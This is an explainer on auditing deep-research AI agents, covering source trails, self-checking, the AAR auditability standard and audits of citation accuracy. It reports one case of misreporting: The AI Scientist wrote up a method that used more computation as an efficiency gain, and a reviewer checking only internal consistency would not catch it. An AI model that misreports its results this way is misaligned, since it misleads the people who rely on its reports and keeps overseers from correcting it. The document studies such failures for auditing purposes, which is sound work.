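# Auditing deep-research agents: source trails, self-checking and rubrics

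## How a deep-research agent works and why its reports are hard to check

A deep-research agent is an AI system that answers a question by planning an investigation, searching the web and writing a long report with citations. It runs a large language model in a loop, in which the model searches, reads the results and chooses its next step. Many systems run several instances of the model at once, with a coordinating agent that divides the question among sub-agents. Each sub-agent handles one part of the work, such as a single search question, and reports back.

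Google's product page, *Gemini Deep Research*, dates the first deep-research product to December 2024. By October 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity all had a research mode, and TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) compared the four on a homeowner's question about heat pumps. The developers present citations as the safeguard. OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, says every report includes them "so you can verify the information". But verifying can mean at least three things, and a report can do well on one and badly on the others: tracing a statement to its source, checking whether that source supports it, and checking whether it is true.

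### From question to report

A deep-research agent starts by planning. In ChatGPT, an intermediate model asks the user clarifying questions and rewrites the request as a longer, more detailed prompt, according to OpenAI's guide for programmers. The research model works from this rewritten version, so the request passes through another model before the search begins. As of late November 2026, the user can also edit the proposed plan and interrupt the run to change its focus or sources. Google's app splits the request into sub-tasks, shows the user the plan, and works out which sub-tasks can run at the same time. Programmers using Google's agent have to switch on plan review, according to the developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*.

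Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the workings of a deep-research agent in the most detail. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, credited the June 2025 post that month with curing his scepticism about multi-agent systems. A lead agent thinks through the question and saves its plan to a separate memory, because the system truncates the agent's working text beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The lead agent then creates sub-agents and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and a boundary for its task. Anthropic learned to insist on this detail after an early brief read only "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

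The sub-agents, usually three to five, search in parallel and adjust their queries as they read. Google estimates about 80 search queries for a typical task on its standard agent and up to 160 on the heavier version, Deep Research Max.

The sub-agents then condense their findings for the lead agent, which is the step that matters most for auditing. Anthropic writes that "the essence of search is compression," and its sub-agents filter what they find because no single agent has room for everything the team has read. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. The lead agent combines the findings, orders more searches if it finds gaps, and writes the report. Other designs divide up the writing as well. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which several agents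 plan, others investigate and draft their own sections in parallel, and a review of the whole report then guides revisions to individual parts.

When the research loop in Anthropic's system ends, the system passes the report and the collected documents to a separate CitationAgent, which looks for where citations belong. OpenAI's research model delivers its final answer with inline citations. According to OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API*, each citation gives the start and end positions of a stretch of the report's text, along with the source's title and web address. It does not include the passage in the source that supports the sentence.

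Some systems also review the draft. Google describes "multiple passes of self-critique" to improve clarity and detail. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announces an agent that spends extra computing time repeatedly reasoning, searching and refining its report. Liu measured the benefit of LongCat's extra editing as a gain in automatically scored readability, with different trends on two benchmarks. These reviews are not fact-checks, though they might catch a factual error. A vendor's guide, *How to Use Claude Deep Research for Cited, Multi-Source Reports*, describes a command that comes closer to fact-checking. The command runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and its sub-agents compare claims against each other and filter out the unverified ones.

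The underlying models have changed faster than this sequence. ChatGPT's deep research runs on OpenAI's latest models by default. Google built its two current agents, both previews from April 2026, on Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Use research on Claude*, Anthropic still offers the Research feature to paying users, with "easy-to-check citations". The engineering post describes the system as it was in mid-2025, so the division of labour may have changed since.

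### One figure on its way to a footnote

An invented example shows the effect that handoffs can have. A city council asks whether it should buy acoustic sensors to detect leaks in water mains. One sub-agent opens a water utility's web page from March 2023 and finds this sentence: "In a six-month pilot in four older districts, the sensors cut leakage by up to 18%, according to preliminary figures from the manufacturer."

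The sub-agent has read thirty pages and has half a page for its notes. It writes, "Utility pilot, 2023: sensors cut leakage by up to 18%." The number is right, but the note omits that it applies to older districts, where there was presumably more leakage to cut, and that it was described as "preliminary". The note also omits that the figure came from the company that sells the sensors, so anyone who reads it will take the figure for the utility's own measurement.

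The coordinator collects notes from five sub-agents, including one that found a university trial with an average reduction of 9%. It combines this result with the utility's figure under one heading: "Leakage reduction: 18% (utility), 9% (university trial)." The entry omits the date of the utility's figure and the words "up to", so readers can't tell from the list that 18% is a best case and 9% is an average.

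Then the coordinator writes the draft. The summary needs a clear sentence, so the coordinator writes: "In recent deployments, utilities using acoustic sensors have cut leakage by 18%." This sentence turns one pilot into several deployments, replaces 2023 with "recent", and omits the university trial, perhaps because the paragraph is about utilities.

Finally, a citation agent searches the collected documents for a source to cite for this sentence. The utility's page would be suitable. But the collection also includes a trade magazine article that mentions "acoustic sensors" next to "18%", where 18% is the share of detected leaks that were on customers' own pipes. If the agent cites the article, the reader gets a working link to a respectable publication that mentions the right device and number but doesn't support the sentence.

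If the agent cites the utility's page instead, the reader can trace the figure, but the sentence still goes well beyond its source. If every qualifier had also survived, the sentence would be faithful to the page, but the manufacturer might still have miscalculated. No model invented a number in this example. Each agent shortened or smoothed a text, as a hurried human assistant might have done.

### The vocabulary

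The leak sensors can also serve to illustrate the terms that auditors use.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement in a report that a reader can check on its own | "Utilities have cut leakage by 18%" is a claim, and the paragraph around it may contain ten more. |
| Source trail | The recorded path from a claim back through intermediate notes to the passage it rests on (researchers also say provenance) | The trail of the 18% figure runs from the draft through the coordinator's list and the sub-agent's note to the utility's sentence. |
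| Grounded | Supported by material the agent retrieved | "A manufacturer reported savings of up to 18%" is grounded even if the manufacturer was wrong. |
| Hallucination | A claim the model made up | The draft promises that the sensors pay for themselves in four years, and the model took that number from nowhere. |
| Misattribution | A claim tied to a source that does not support it, whether or not the claim is true | The leakage figure carries a footnote to the article about customers' pipes. |
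| Trace | The step-by-step record of a run: plans, searches, pages read, tool results and written reasoning | The trace holds the search query that led to the utility's page and the full text the sub-agent saw there. |
| Rubric | A list of explicit, usually weighted criteria for scoring an answer | A rubric for the council's report gives five points for naming who measured the savings and two for the price per sensor. |
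| LLM judge | A language model that scores another model's output | A second model reads the report and gives it 0.7 out of 1 for citation accuracy. |
| Verifier | A model or agent that decides whether to accept a claim or answer | A verifier opens the utility's page, finds the words "up to" and rejects the sentence. |

Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, measures it against the evidence that the agent retrieved. Under this kind of measure, a true statement can count as a hallucination if the model remembered it from training and no retrieved page contains it, even though someone checking only whether the statement is true would accept it.

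### Why auditing is hard

One obstacle to checking a report is the amount of text behind it. Google estimates that a Deep Research Max task uses up to 900,000 tokens of input, 50 to 70% of which is text that the system has already processed and reuses. A task at that limit would still include at least 270,000 tokens of new text, or roughly 200,000 words, which would take a person over thirteen hours to read at 250 words a minute. The report itself costs between three and seven dollars and usually takes less than twenty minutes to produce. The traces used in the work on DeepVerifier, an agent that checks its own answer, were even longer, averaging 8.2 million tokens.

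Outsiders often have no full trace to read. ChatGPT shows the user a list of sources and an activity history, and OpenAI's API lists the searches, the pages opened, the code the agent ran and its reasoning steps. Google's API offers summaries of the agent's reasoning, but they are off by default. *Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical analyst who asks such a system for the top complaints about a company's products and gets back a polished paragraph reporting only minor ones. She cannot tell whether the filter for "complaints" left out an important set of documents. To find out, she would have to go through the reasoning trace, if there is one, and redo parts of the analysis by hand.

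Published research systems are not much more open. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out stages of scientific research, a wider class than report writers. Of these, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run. The code alone is of little use for checking a report. Anthropic notes that its agents make different decisions from one run to the next even with identical prompts, so a second run may never open the page a disputed sentence was based on.

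Even a complete log may not link sources to the sentences they support. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that agent logs record actions, such as which queries, papers and code the agent used. For the leak sensors, the log would prove that a sub-agent opened the utility's page at a certain minute, but not which sentence in the draft drew on that page. The auditor would have to work that out from the wording.

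The agent's condensed notes make its report harder to check. Rasheed and colleagues distinguish between two uses of a summary. A short summary works well for an agent in the middle of a run, which needs to know what it has covered and where to search next. An auditor needs to trace a conclusion back to its evidence, and the same summary usually leaves out the links between them. The effect depends on what the writing agent can see. NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent* documents an open-source pipeline in which the writer has no search tools and works from the plan, the researchers' notes and a register of captured sources. If a researcher's note has dropped a qualifier such as "up to", the writer cannot search again to recover it.

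Adding citations after the text is written creates a different problem. A citation agent starts from a finished sentence and looks for a passage to match it, whereas someone who cites while reading starts from the passage and writes what it supports. The agent's method favours a source that resembles the sentence over the one the sentence came from. Rasheed and colleagues see the same weakness in search tools that rank documents by similarity of meaning. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention both, including those that tested the effect and refuted it. I would not assume that Anthropic's CitationAgent fully shares this weakness, because it has access to the collected documents and may well be able to tell a refutation from a confirmation.

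Anthropic writes that this step "ensures all claims are properly attributed to their sources", which describes the step's aim. In one audit that Rasheed and colleagues cite, citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80% across systems.

A reviewing agent could in principle catch all of these errors, but Rasheed and colleagues argue that it often works from the same evidence as the writer and so can only check whether the report is internally consistent. Their example comes from The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers. Its task was to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. The new method improved accuracy but used more computation, and the finished paper still presented it as an improvement in efficiency. A reviewer that compares the methods section with the results section finds nothing wrong. Rasheed and colleagues' paper is a position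 piece and doesn't count how many systems have this flaw, but the same reasoning applies to the leak sensors, where a reviewer with only the coordinator's list would approve the 18%.

Letting the reviewer open the original pages removes that limit, but the review still depends on the reviewer's own judgment. According to Ding and colleagues, the 2023 ChemCrow paper, about a chemistry agent, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that result is only a reason to measure how well today's checkers work. Anthropic later had a similar experience when it scored its research system with an LLM judge and a rubric that covered factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. It was human testers who noticed that early agents kept choosing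 content farms, sites written to rank high in search results, over academic papers and other more authoritative sources.

### Four mechanisms

Researchers and developers have tried four main remedies, often in combination. Source tracking keeps each claim linked to its source passage through every handoff, so the 18% would reach the draft with the utility's sentence attached. Self-checking, or self-verification, has the system test its own claims or answers before delivering them, often with the same model that wrote them. Rubric grading scores the report against explicit criteria, either to compare systems or to train a model to score higher. Recorded decision paths preserve the agent's plans, searches and choices in searchable form, so that an auditor can find the step where "up to 18%" became "18%".

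## A proposed standard with four measures of auditability

In a February 2026 position paper, Rasheed and colleagues proposed Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR), a standard for checkable research agents. It consists of a test, a design for the source trail and four measures. They did not build or score any agents, and their one worked example is an illustration.

### Checking must cost less than producing

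Under the standard, an agent is auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The reviewers may use only the agent's output, a structured source trail and the cited sources. If they have to rerun experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs, the agent fails. The AI Scientist failed this standard with its paper on "efficient" training. The paper's method used 23% more computing operations and 18% more time, and outside evaluators needed hours with the code and logs to work out what had gone wrong.

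It is unclear from the definition whose effort counts as generation. A commercial agent needs only minutes to write a long report, and nobody could check one properly in a small fraction of that time, so the comparison only makes sense if generation means a person doing the research by hand. In their conclusion, Rasheed and colleagues ask whether a human can verify the work faster than they could redo it. They give no figure for "far less".

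### A graph of sources, inferences and claims

The source trail takes the form of a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. The agent would build one for each question, with three kinds of node:

- A source node holds an identifier, a web address or DOI (a permanent document number), an excerpt and a timestamp.
- A reasoning node holds an inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the name of the model that made it.
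- A claim node holds a statement and its location in the report.

Each arrow is labeled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". A "supports" arrow also has an entailment score from 0 to 1, which measures how strongly a passage, if true, implies that a claim is true. An auditor traces a claim by following the arrows backward to every inference and source behind it. In the leak-sensor example, she would trace the claim back to the utility's "up to 18%".

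Two rules limit what the graph can hold. No arrow may enter a source node, so the agent can't draw "contradicts" directly between two studies and has to record the conflict through an inference or a claim. No arrow may leave a claim node, so one claim can't support another, although a report's conclusions usually rest on its earlier findings. Chain-of-Evidence, a rival standard from Google researchers in *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), does let a conclusion derive from numerical claims and claims about method.

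### The four measures

| Measure | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage (PCov) | Can a reader trace the claims? | Claims with a complete path to sources ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness (PSnd) | Do the cited sources support the claims? | Citation pairs (c, s) with v(c, s) > τ ÷ all citation pairs |
| Contradiction transparency (CTran) | Does the report disclose conflicts in the evidence? | Conflicts detected and reported ÷ all conflicts between sources |
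| Audit effort (AEff) | How long does checking take? | Total minutes experts need for a sample of claims ÷ number of claims in the sample |

In the formula for soundness, a citation pair is a claim c and a source s cited for it. v(c, s) is how strongly s entails c, and τ is a threshold that each field chooses. A conflict is a pair of sources whose claims contradict each other.

Contradiction transparency is the hardest of these to calculate, because somebody first has to find every conflict among the sources. It also misses conflicts with studies the agent never retrieved. Measuring audit effort requires human trials, so Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as a quick substitute. But this count can understate the effort, because a path's only source may be a forty-page statistical paper. The time spent checking also doesn't show whether the checkers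 were right. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts' initial accuracy on claims with known answers was only 60.8%.

None of the four measures truth, so a report that faithfully repeats its sources' mistakes can still get full marks.

### Four sources and three claims

The worked example concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers. A user asks whether RAG makes long answers more accurate than a model's memory alone. The agent retrieves four sources, s1 to s4, and makes three claims:

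- c1: RAG achieves 14–18% higher accuracy.
- c2: RAG is the preferred architecture for all factual tasks.
- c3: The improvements hold across model sizes and domains.

The first version of the agent goes straight from sources to claims. Only c1 has a complete path, so coverage is 1/3, or 0.33. Only one of the four citation pairs has an entailment score above the 0.5 threshold, so soundness is 1/4, or 0.25.

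Rasheed and colleagues give two explanations for the 0.25. In the figure's caption, they count one valid citation pair out of four, which is what the definition requires. In the main text, they attribute it to one of four claim nodes having a complete path, but the example has only three claims, and complete paths are used to measure coverage.

Contradiction transparency is 0 because the agent disclosed no contradictions. The caption lists two hidden contradictions, one between s3 and c1 and one between s4 and c3. Strictly, the formula counts only conflicts between two sources, but the score is 0 whether or not these two count. Although s3 contradicts c1, c1 still passes the coverage test.

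Coverage and soundness also need to be read together. If the agent deleted its three failing citations, soundness would rise from 0.25 to 1.0, but coverage would stay at 0.33, revealing that the claims had not improved.

The second version uses the same sources, records three reasoning nodes and scores 1.0 on all three measures. The graph can't account for all of this gain. If no source entails the sweeping claim c2, adding a reasoning node between source and claim won't change that, and the agent would have to narrow or drop the claim. The example therefore assumes that an agent that records the gap will also repair it.

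### Logs, W3C PROV and PROV-AGENT

The best-known standard for recording where data came from is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It has three basic classes: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). Its relations include "used", "was generated by" and "was attributed to". In the leak-sensor example, a PROV record would show that the writing step used the utility's page and generated the draft, but the record would be just as accurate if the page refuted the draft. Rasheed and colleagues therefore make the same objection to PROV as to action logs.

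*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It adds record types for the agent, each tool it runs, each call to a model, the prompt, the model's settings and the response, and links these to the surrounding data and computing steps. The demonstration imitates a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A physics model explores options for the next layer, a separate step scores them, and an agent running GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so an early mistake can spread. A user can trace a surprising choice at layer 2 back to the prompt and response behind it, or forward to the layers it affected.

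An auditor of the leak report could use such a record to retrieve the page that the sub-agent read and the note it wrote. She would still have to compare the two texts herself to notice the missing "up to", because PROV-AGENT has no relation that records whether a source supports a claim. Developers could add such a relation. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes PROV records attached to graphs that link evidence to claims, and Rasheed and colleagues call PROV a foundation.

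They overstate their case against logs. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, agree that seeing every event is not enough for an audit, but they build the missing graph from the ordinary session records of an unmodified coding agent. Software first copies the transcript and sorts it into fixed records. A model then groups the records into steps and phases and draws the arrows, including "supports" and "checked by". In one trial, an agent analysed hourly air-quality data, and a reviewer could trace its final claim back through the plot and tables to the script, including a failed first run and its repair. Kim, Miao and Liu warn that the model's groupings and arrows can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records in view. They report two case studies and didn't measure how long reviewers took.

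A good log can therefore yield a usable graph, though the arrows are a model's interpretation, made after the run. Arrows that the agent draws during the run can be wrong too. Ding and colleagues point out that provenance does not guarantee that the recorded graph is the one the agent ran. The agent can draw a "supports" arrow where there is no support, just as it can write an unsupported sentence, so it is worth keeping the log as well.

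### Can similarity represent support?

Rasheed and colleagues support their criticism of similarity search with a mathematical argument. Similarity search tools convert texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts about similar things close together. They then rank documents by cosine similarity, which for two embeddings a and b is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). Swapping a and b leaves the result unchanged, but support is not symmetric. A paper showing that a catalyst enables a reaction supports the claim that it does, but the claim doesn't prove anything about the paper's methods. Cosine similarity also has no separate value for contradiction, so searches return refuting studies alongside confirming ones. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor better training can fix the resulting citation errors.

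The argument is sound for the similarity score, but it covers only the search. The search narrows down the material, and a language model then reads the remaining passages, including words like "did not" and "up to". *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in a question-answering system for scientists.

The AAR standard itself depends on models being able to judge whether a passage supports a claim. In the worked example, Rasheed and colleagues calculate soundness using entailment scores from natural language inference, a task in which a trained model reads two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second. Models do misjudge passages, but the error rate has to be measured, and better training may well lower it.

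A narrower worry survives. The search decides what the model gets to read, and a refutation in unfamiliar terms may never reach it.

### Objections on scale, cost and delay

Rasheed and colleagues argue that even a perfectly correct report needs a source trail, because a reader still has to find out which of dozens of papers supports which claim. This is their reply to researchers who expect larger models to make such a standard unnecessary. The argument seems right, and it doesn't depend on how good the models are. Their evidence that current systems keep failing is more dated, since much of it concerns The AI Scientist, from 2024, and models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

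On cost, they cite systems such as Knowledge Graph of Thoughts, in which representing a task as a graph made agents cheaper and more successful, and they estimate that automated graph checks take milliseconds per claim. But those graphs help an agent solve its task rather than record evidence for an auditor. Looking up whether a path exists may take only milliseconds, but judging whether a passage entails a claim normally requires a model call for every citation pair.

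Critics also say constant checking would cancel out the speed that makes agents useful. Rasheed and colleagues want the checks to run while the agent writes, with unverified claims blocked from the report. They expect a short delay to save much longer debugging later, but they give no timings for the delay or the debugging.

### Attempts to measure something similar

No published study appears to have calculated all four measures on a working agent. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, found no benchmark that evaluates complete provenance across evidence, tools, memory and traces. Several groups have measured something close to one or two of the four, mostly on agents that run experiments and write papers.

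For coverage, Meng and colleagues checked 639 numerical claims in 15 papers by their own system, ScientistOne, and matched 627 (98.1%) to a line in the experiment log. But *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run, so a check that only looked for the value somewhere in the agent's files accepted almost all of them. A stricter checker was precise, but most of the claims it couldn't certify were traceable, so a low coverage score doesn't show that the claims are false.

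Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, come closest to measuring coverage and soundness together. They checked claims from four systems against the relevant literature sources, code or experiments, and sorted them into supported, mismatched and unverifiable. Their counts add up to 172 unverifiable results in 344 checks (half) on three existing systems, compared with 26 in 362 for XCIENTIST, the system they built to keep records of this evidence. Confirmed mismatches were rare in both groups, at 14 and 3, so better records mainly allowed the auditors to reach a verdict.

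For contradiction transparency, the nearest relative is the finding of Venkit et al., in *DeepTRACE*, that deep-research agents remain highly one-sided on debate questions.

Evidence on audit effort is mixed. In *FactReview* (2026), reviewers of 36 papers spent 74.1% less time and found an average of 9.4 issues per paper instead of 5.6 when they used reports that linked each judgement to its evidence. The reports also supplied the judgements, though, so the links alone may not explain the time saved. *AutoResearch* (2026) says that a provenance layer reduces the effort of tracing a claim but not the effort of judging it.

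Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested whether people act on such links. They had 26 NASA researchers edit text written by a language model, once with ordinary source citations and once with each claim matched to its evidence. With the matched evidence, average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. Yet the researchers kept about as much of the model's text as they did with ordinary citations, and they found the interface harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that time pressure and the effort of learning the interface left little energy for editing. Rasheed and colleagues define audit effort as the time an expert needs to check a claim, so a low figure would not mean that busy readers actually check.

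## Audits of the citations in commercial research reports

Few people will open every link in a report with a hundred citations, so several research groups have automated the job. Their software downloads each cited page and asks an LLM judge whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. This comes close to the soundness measure that Rasheed and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't test whether the sentence is true. In three audits, the share of citations that passed was 78 to 94%, 40 to 80% and, most recently, 39 to 77%.

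### Working links, unsupported facts

The most recent figures come from the accounting and consulting firm PwC. In May 2026, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models, 11 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers ran each model in their own research agent, which had web search, rules for formatting citations and a minimum amount of searching. The 130 questions came from two public collections: DeepResearch Bench, which consists of research tasks written by experts, and BrowseComp, which asks for single facts that are hard to find.

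The agent writes its reports in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for links and headings. A parser collects every link and footnote, splits the text into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citation. If a sentence has no citation, the parser gives it the next one in the passage. No language model takes part in this step, so the same report always yields the same pairs. Each pair then goes through three tests:

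- **Link works:** the software checks whether the page loads.
- **Relevant content:** an LLM judge decides whether the page is about the same topic as the claim.
- **Fact check:** an LLM judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the page.

For the 11 commercial models, 94 to 100% of links worked and 81 to 96% of the linked pages were relevant. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had only one broken link in 2,159 checks, and 94% of its linked pages were relevant, but they supported only 48% of its claims. Newer models did not always do better on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (59%) beat Sonnet 4.5 (52%), but GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 (59%), and Claude Opus 4.6 (54%) scored far below Opus 4.5.

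*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, gives a typical example of this failure. An agent wrote that the UK's competition regulator closed its investigation of Amazon's marketplace in February 2024, and cited the regulator's page on the case. The link works and the page is about the right investigation, but its timetable gives the closing date as 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for a takeover, $35 billion, but cited a web address that had apparently never existed, so readers could not use the citation to check the figure.

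### More searches, lower scores

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much the agent could search. They repeated the fact check with seven different limits on tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as one web search).

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
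| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues describe the decline in support as "approximately 42% on average", meaning 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points, or 79% of its starting score, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22 points, or 28%.

They attribute the decline to information overload, arguing that a model mixes up the sources of facts more easily when it has to combine more passages. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because limiting the searches changes what the agent writes as well as how much it has to read. After two searches, an agent will probably write a short report with a few claims taken straight from a page. After 150, it has material for a longer report with more comparisons and generalisations, which are harder to support with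 any one source. Holding the length of the report constant would help to separate the two effects.

The samples may also be very small. Onweller and colleagues don't say how many citations each percentage is based on, but the smallest counts that fit Claude's first and last scores are 4 out of 5 and 11 out of 19. Chance could easily produce that difference, although the fairly steady decline in between makes chance a less likely explanation. For GPT-5.4 the smallest counts are 11 out of 14 and 20 out of 120, a much more convincing drop. But GPT-5.4 scored 48% in the main test, where the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls, and only 17 to 37% at limits of 70 to 150, so the exact scores evidently depend on more than the number of searches.

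### What could depress the scores

PwC's method could fail a citation that a careful reader would accept, partly because the judge may receive too little of the source. For the relevance test, the software cuts each page to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't mention a cut for the fact check, but in their outline of the procedure, both tests use the same page content. If the cut applies to both, the judge will treat a figure on page 12 of a long document as missing.

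The fact check also has only two outcomes. A claim scores 0 if the page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. GPT-5.4's score of 48% therefore doesn't mean that the other 52% of its claims were false, or even that the sources contradicted them.

The rule for sentences without their own citation may matter more. Suppose a report says in three sentences that leak sensors detect the sound of escaping water, that they cost a few hundred dollars each and that one utility cut leakage by up to 18%, with only a link to the utility's page at the end. The parser attaches the link to all three sentences. If the page supports only the last one, the passage scores one out of three. This is partly fair, because many readers take a closing citation to cover everything before it. But if the link was meant only for the last sentence, the other two are uncited rather than wrongly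 cited. When a sentence has two citations, the judge tests each one separately, so two sources that each support half of the sentence can both fail.

PwC's researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. The number of questions is also unclear, because success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% match 25 and 29 reports out of 30 but don't match any whole number out of 130.

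The same rules applied to every model, so they can't by themselves explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5 Mini. They could still distort the ranking, because a model that puts one citation at the end of each paragraph loses more points than a model that cites every sentence. The gap between relevance and support is more reliable than the exact percentages, though truncating the source text or using a strict judge would widen it.

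### Two matrices and eight measures

Onweller and colleagues tested models in their own agent, whereas Venkit et al., a team from Salesforce and Microsoft, tested the products people use. For their audit, DeepTRACE, they wrote browser scripts that submitted 303 questions to the public websites of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, You.com and Gemini. The results describe these products as of 27 August 2025.

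An LLM judge splits each answer into statements, and the software then builds two matrices, each with one row per statement and one column per source. In the citation matrix C, the entry C<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if statement i cites source j and 0 otherwise. In the support matrix S, the entry S<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if source j supports statement i, whether or not the statement cites it. The two citation measures follow from these:

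- Citation accuracy = Σ C<sub>ij</sub>S<sub>ij</sub> ÷ Σ C<sub>ij</sub>
- Citation thoroughness = Σ C<sub>ij</sub>S<sub>ij</sub> ÷ Σ S<sub>ij</sub>

In the worked example, an answer has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four of the citations are correct, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support matrix shows ten cases where a source supports a statement, so thoroughness is 4/10. A low thoroughness score isn't necessarily a problem for readers, because one good citation is often enough even when three sources support the statement.

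| Measure | What it counts | Range across six deep-research modes |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Answers to debate questions that give only one side | 0–95% |
| Overconfident answer | One-sided answers in a very confident tone | 0–20% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question | 12–88% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | 0–66% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 13–98% |
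| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support the relevant statements | 6–88% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 39–79% |
| Citation thoroughness | Cases of support that the answer cites | 9–97% |

The support matrix lets the auditors find statements that no source in the list supports, which citation accuracy does not measure. GPT-5's deep-research mode had the lowest share of relevant statements without support, at 12.5%, and Perplexity's had the highest, at 97.5%.

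The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. Its reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were correct, which makes three or four correct citations per report. But if only 2.5% of its relevant statements had support, the average report contained less than one supported relevant statement. Nearly all the correct citations would then have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, such as introductions. Also, for three of the seven systems, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although nothing in their definitions requires this. Both measures need caution until someone repeats the audit.

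GPT-5 was the default judge. On a sample of 100 support decisions, its correlation with human labels was 0.62. If the yes and no answers were evenly split and the errors ran equally in both directions, GPT-5 would have agreed with the human labels on about 81 of the 100. A judge with that error rate would give a perfect report only about 81%, close to the 79% that GPT-5's own reports received.

The first measure in the table concerns a different failure, one-sided answers. The 168 debate questions lean to one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Leaving aside one You.com mode that scored 0, between 55% (GPT-5) and 95% (Copilot) of the deep-research answers contained nothing for the other side. The measure is harsh because an agent that simply answers such a question as asked counts as one-sided. However, Venkit et al. also show GPT-5 taking opposite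 sides when they reversed the question, so a user's opinion can determine what evidence the report presents, even though every citation in it could be correct.

### The FACT test

The highest figures come from Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*. They asked experts to write 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English, and scored the resulting reports separately for quality and for citations. The citation scoring, called FACT, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. The model extracts each statement that has a citation, merges statements that take the same fact from the same page, and checks whether the page supports each remaining statement. FACT reports the percentage of citations that are supported and the average number of supported citations per report.

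*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises the results as 78% for OpenAI's deep research to 94% for Claude with search, but this range combines scores from two groups. The four deep-research agents scored between 78% (OpenAI) and 90% (Perplexity). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model with a search tool, scored 94%, and other models in that group scored as low as 39%. The range widened in the version of the paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. An online summary of *DeepResearch Bench* lists Doubao, a Chinese agent, at 53% and an open-source LangChain agent running GPT-5 at 33%.

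FACT checks only statements that have citations, so an agent can score 95% even if half its report has none. The main paper's comparison with human experts covers the quality scores, but not the accuracy of FACT's judgments about whether a source supports a statement.

### Why the audits disagree

Two of the audits tested three of the same products, a few months apart. In the table below, the numbers of citations for DeepTRACE are estimates from its published averages.

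| Product | FACT: accuracy | FACT: supported citations per report | DeepTRACE: accuracy | DeepTRACE: supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 78% | 41 | 79% | about 160 |
| Perplexity deep research | 90% | 31 | 58% | about 3 |
| Gemini deep research | 81% | 111 | 50% | about 2 |

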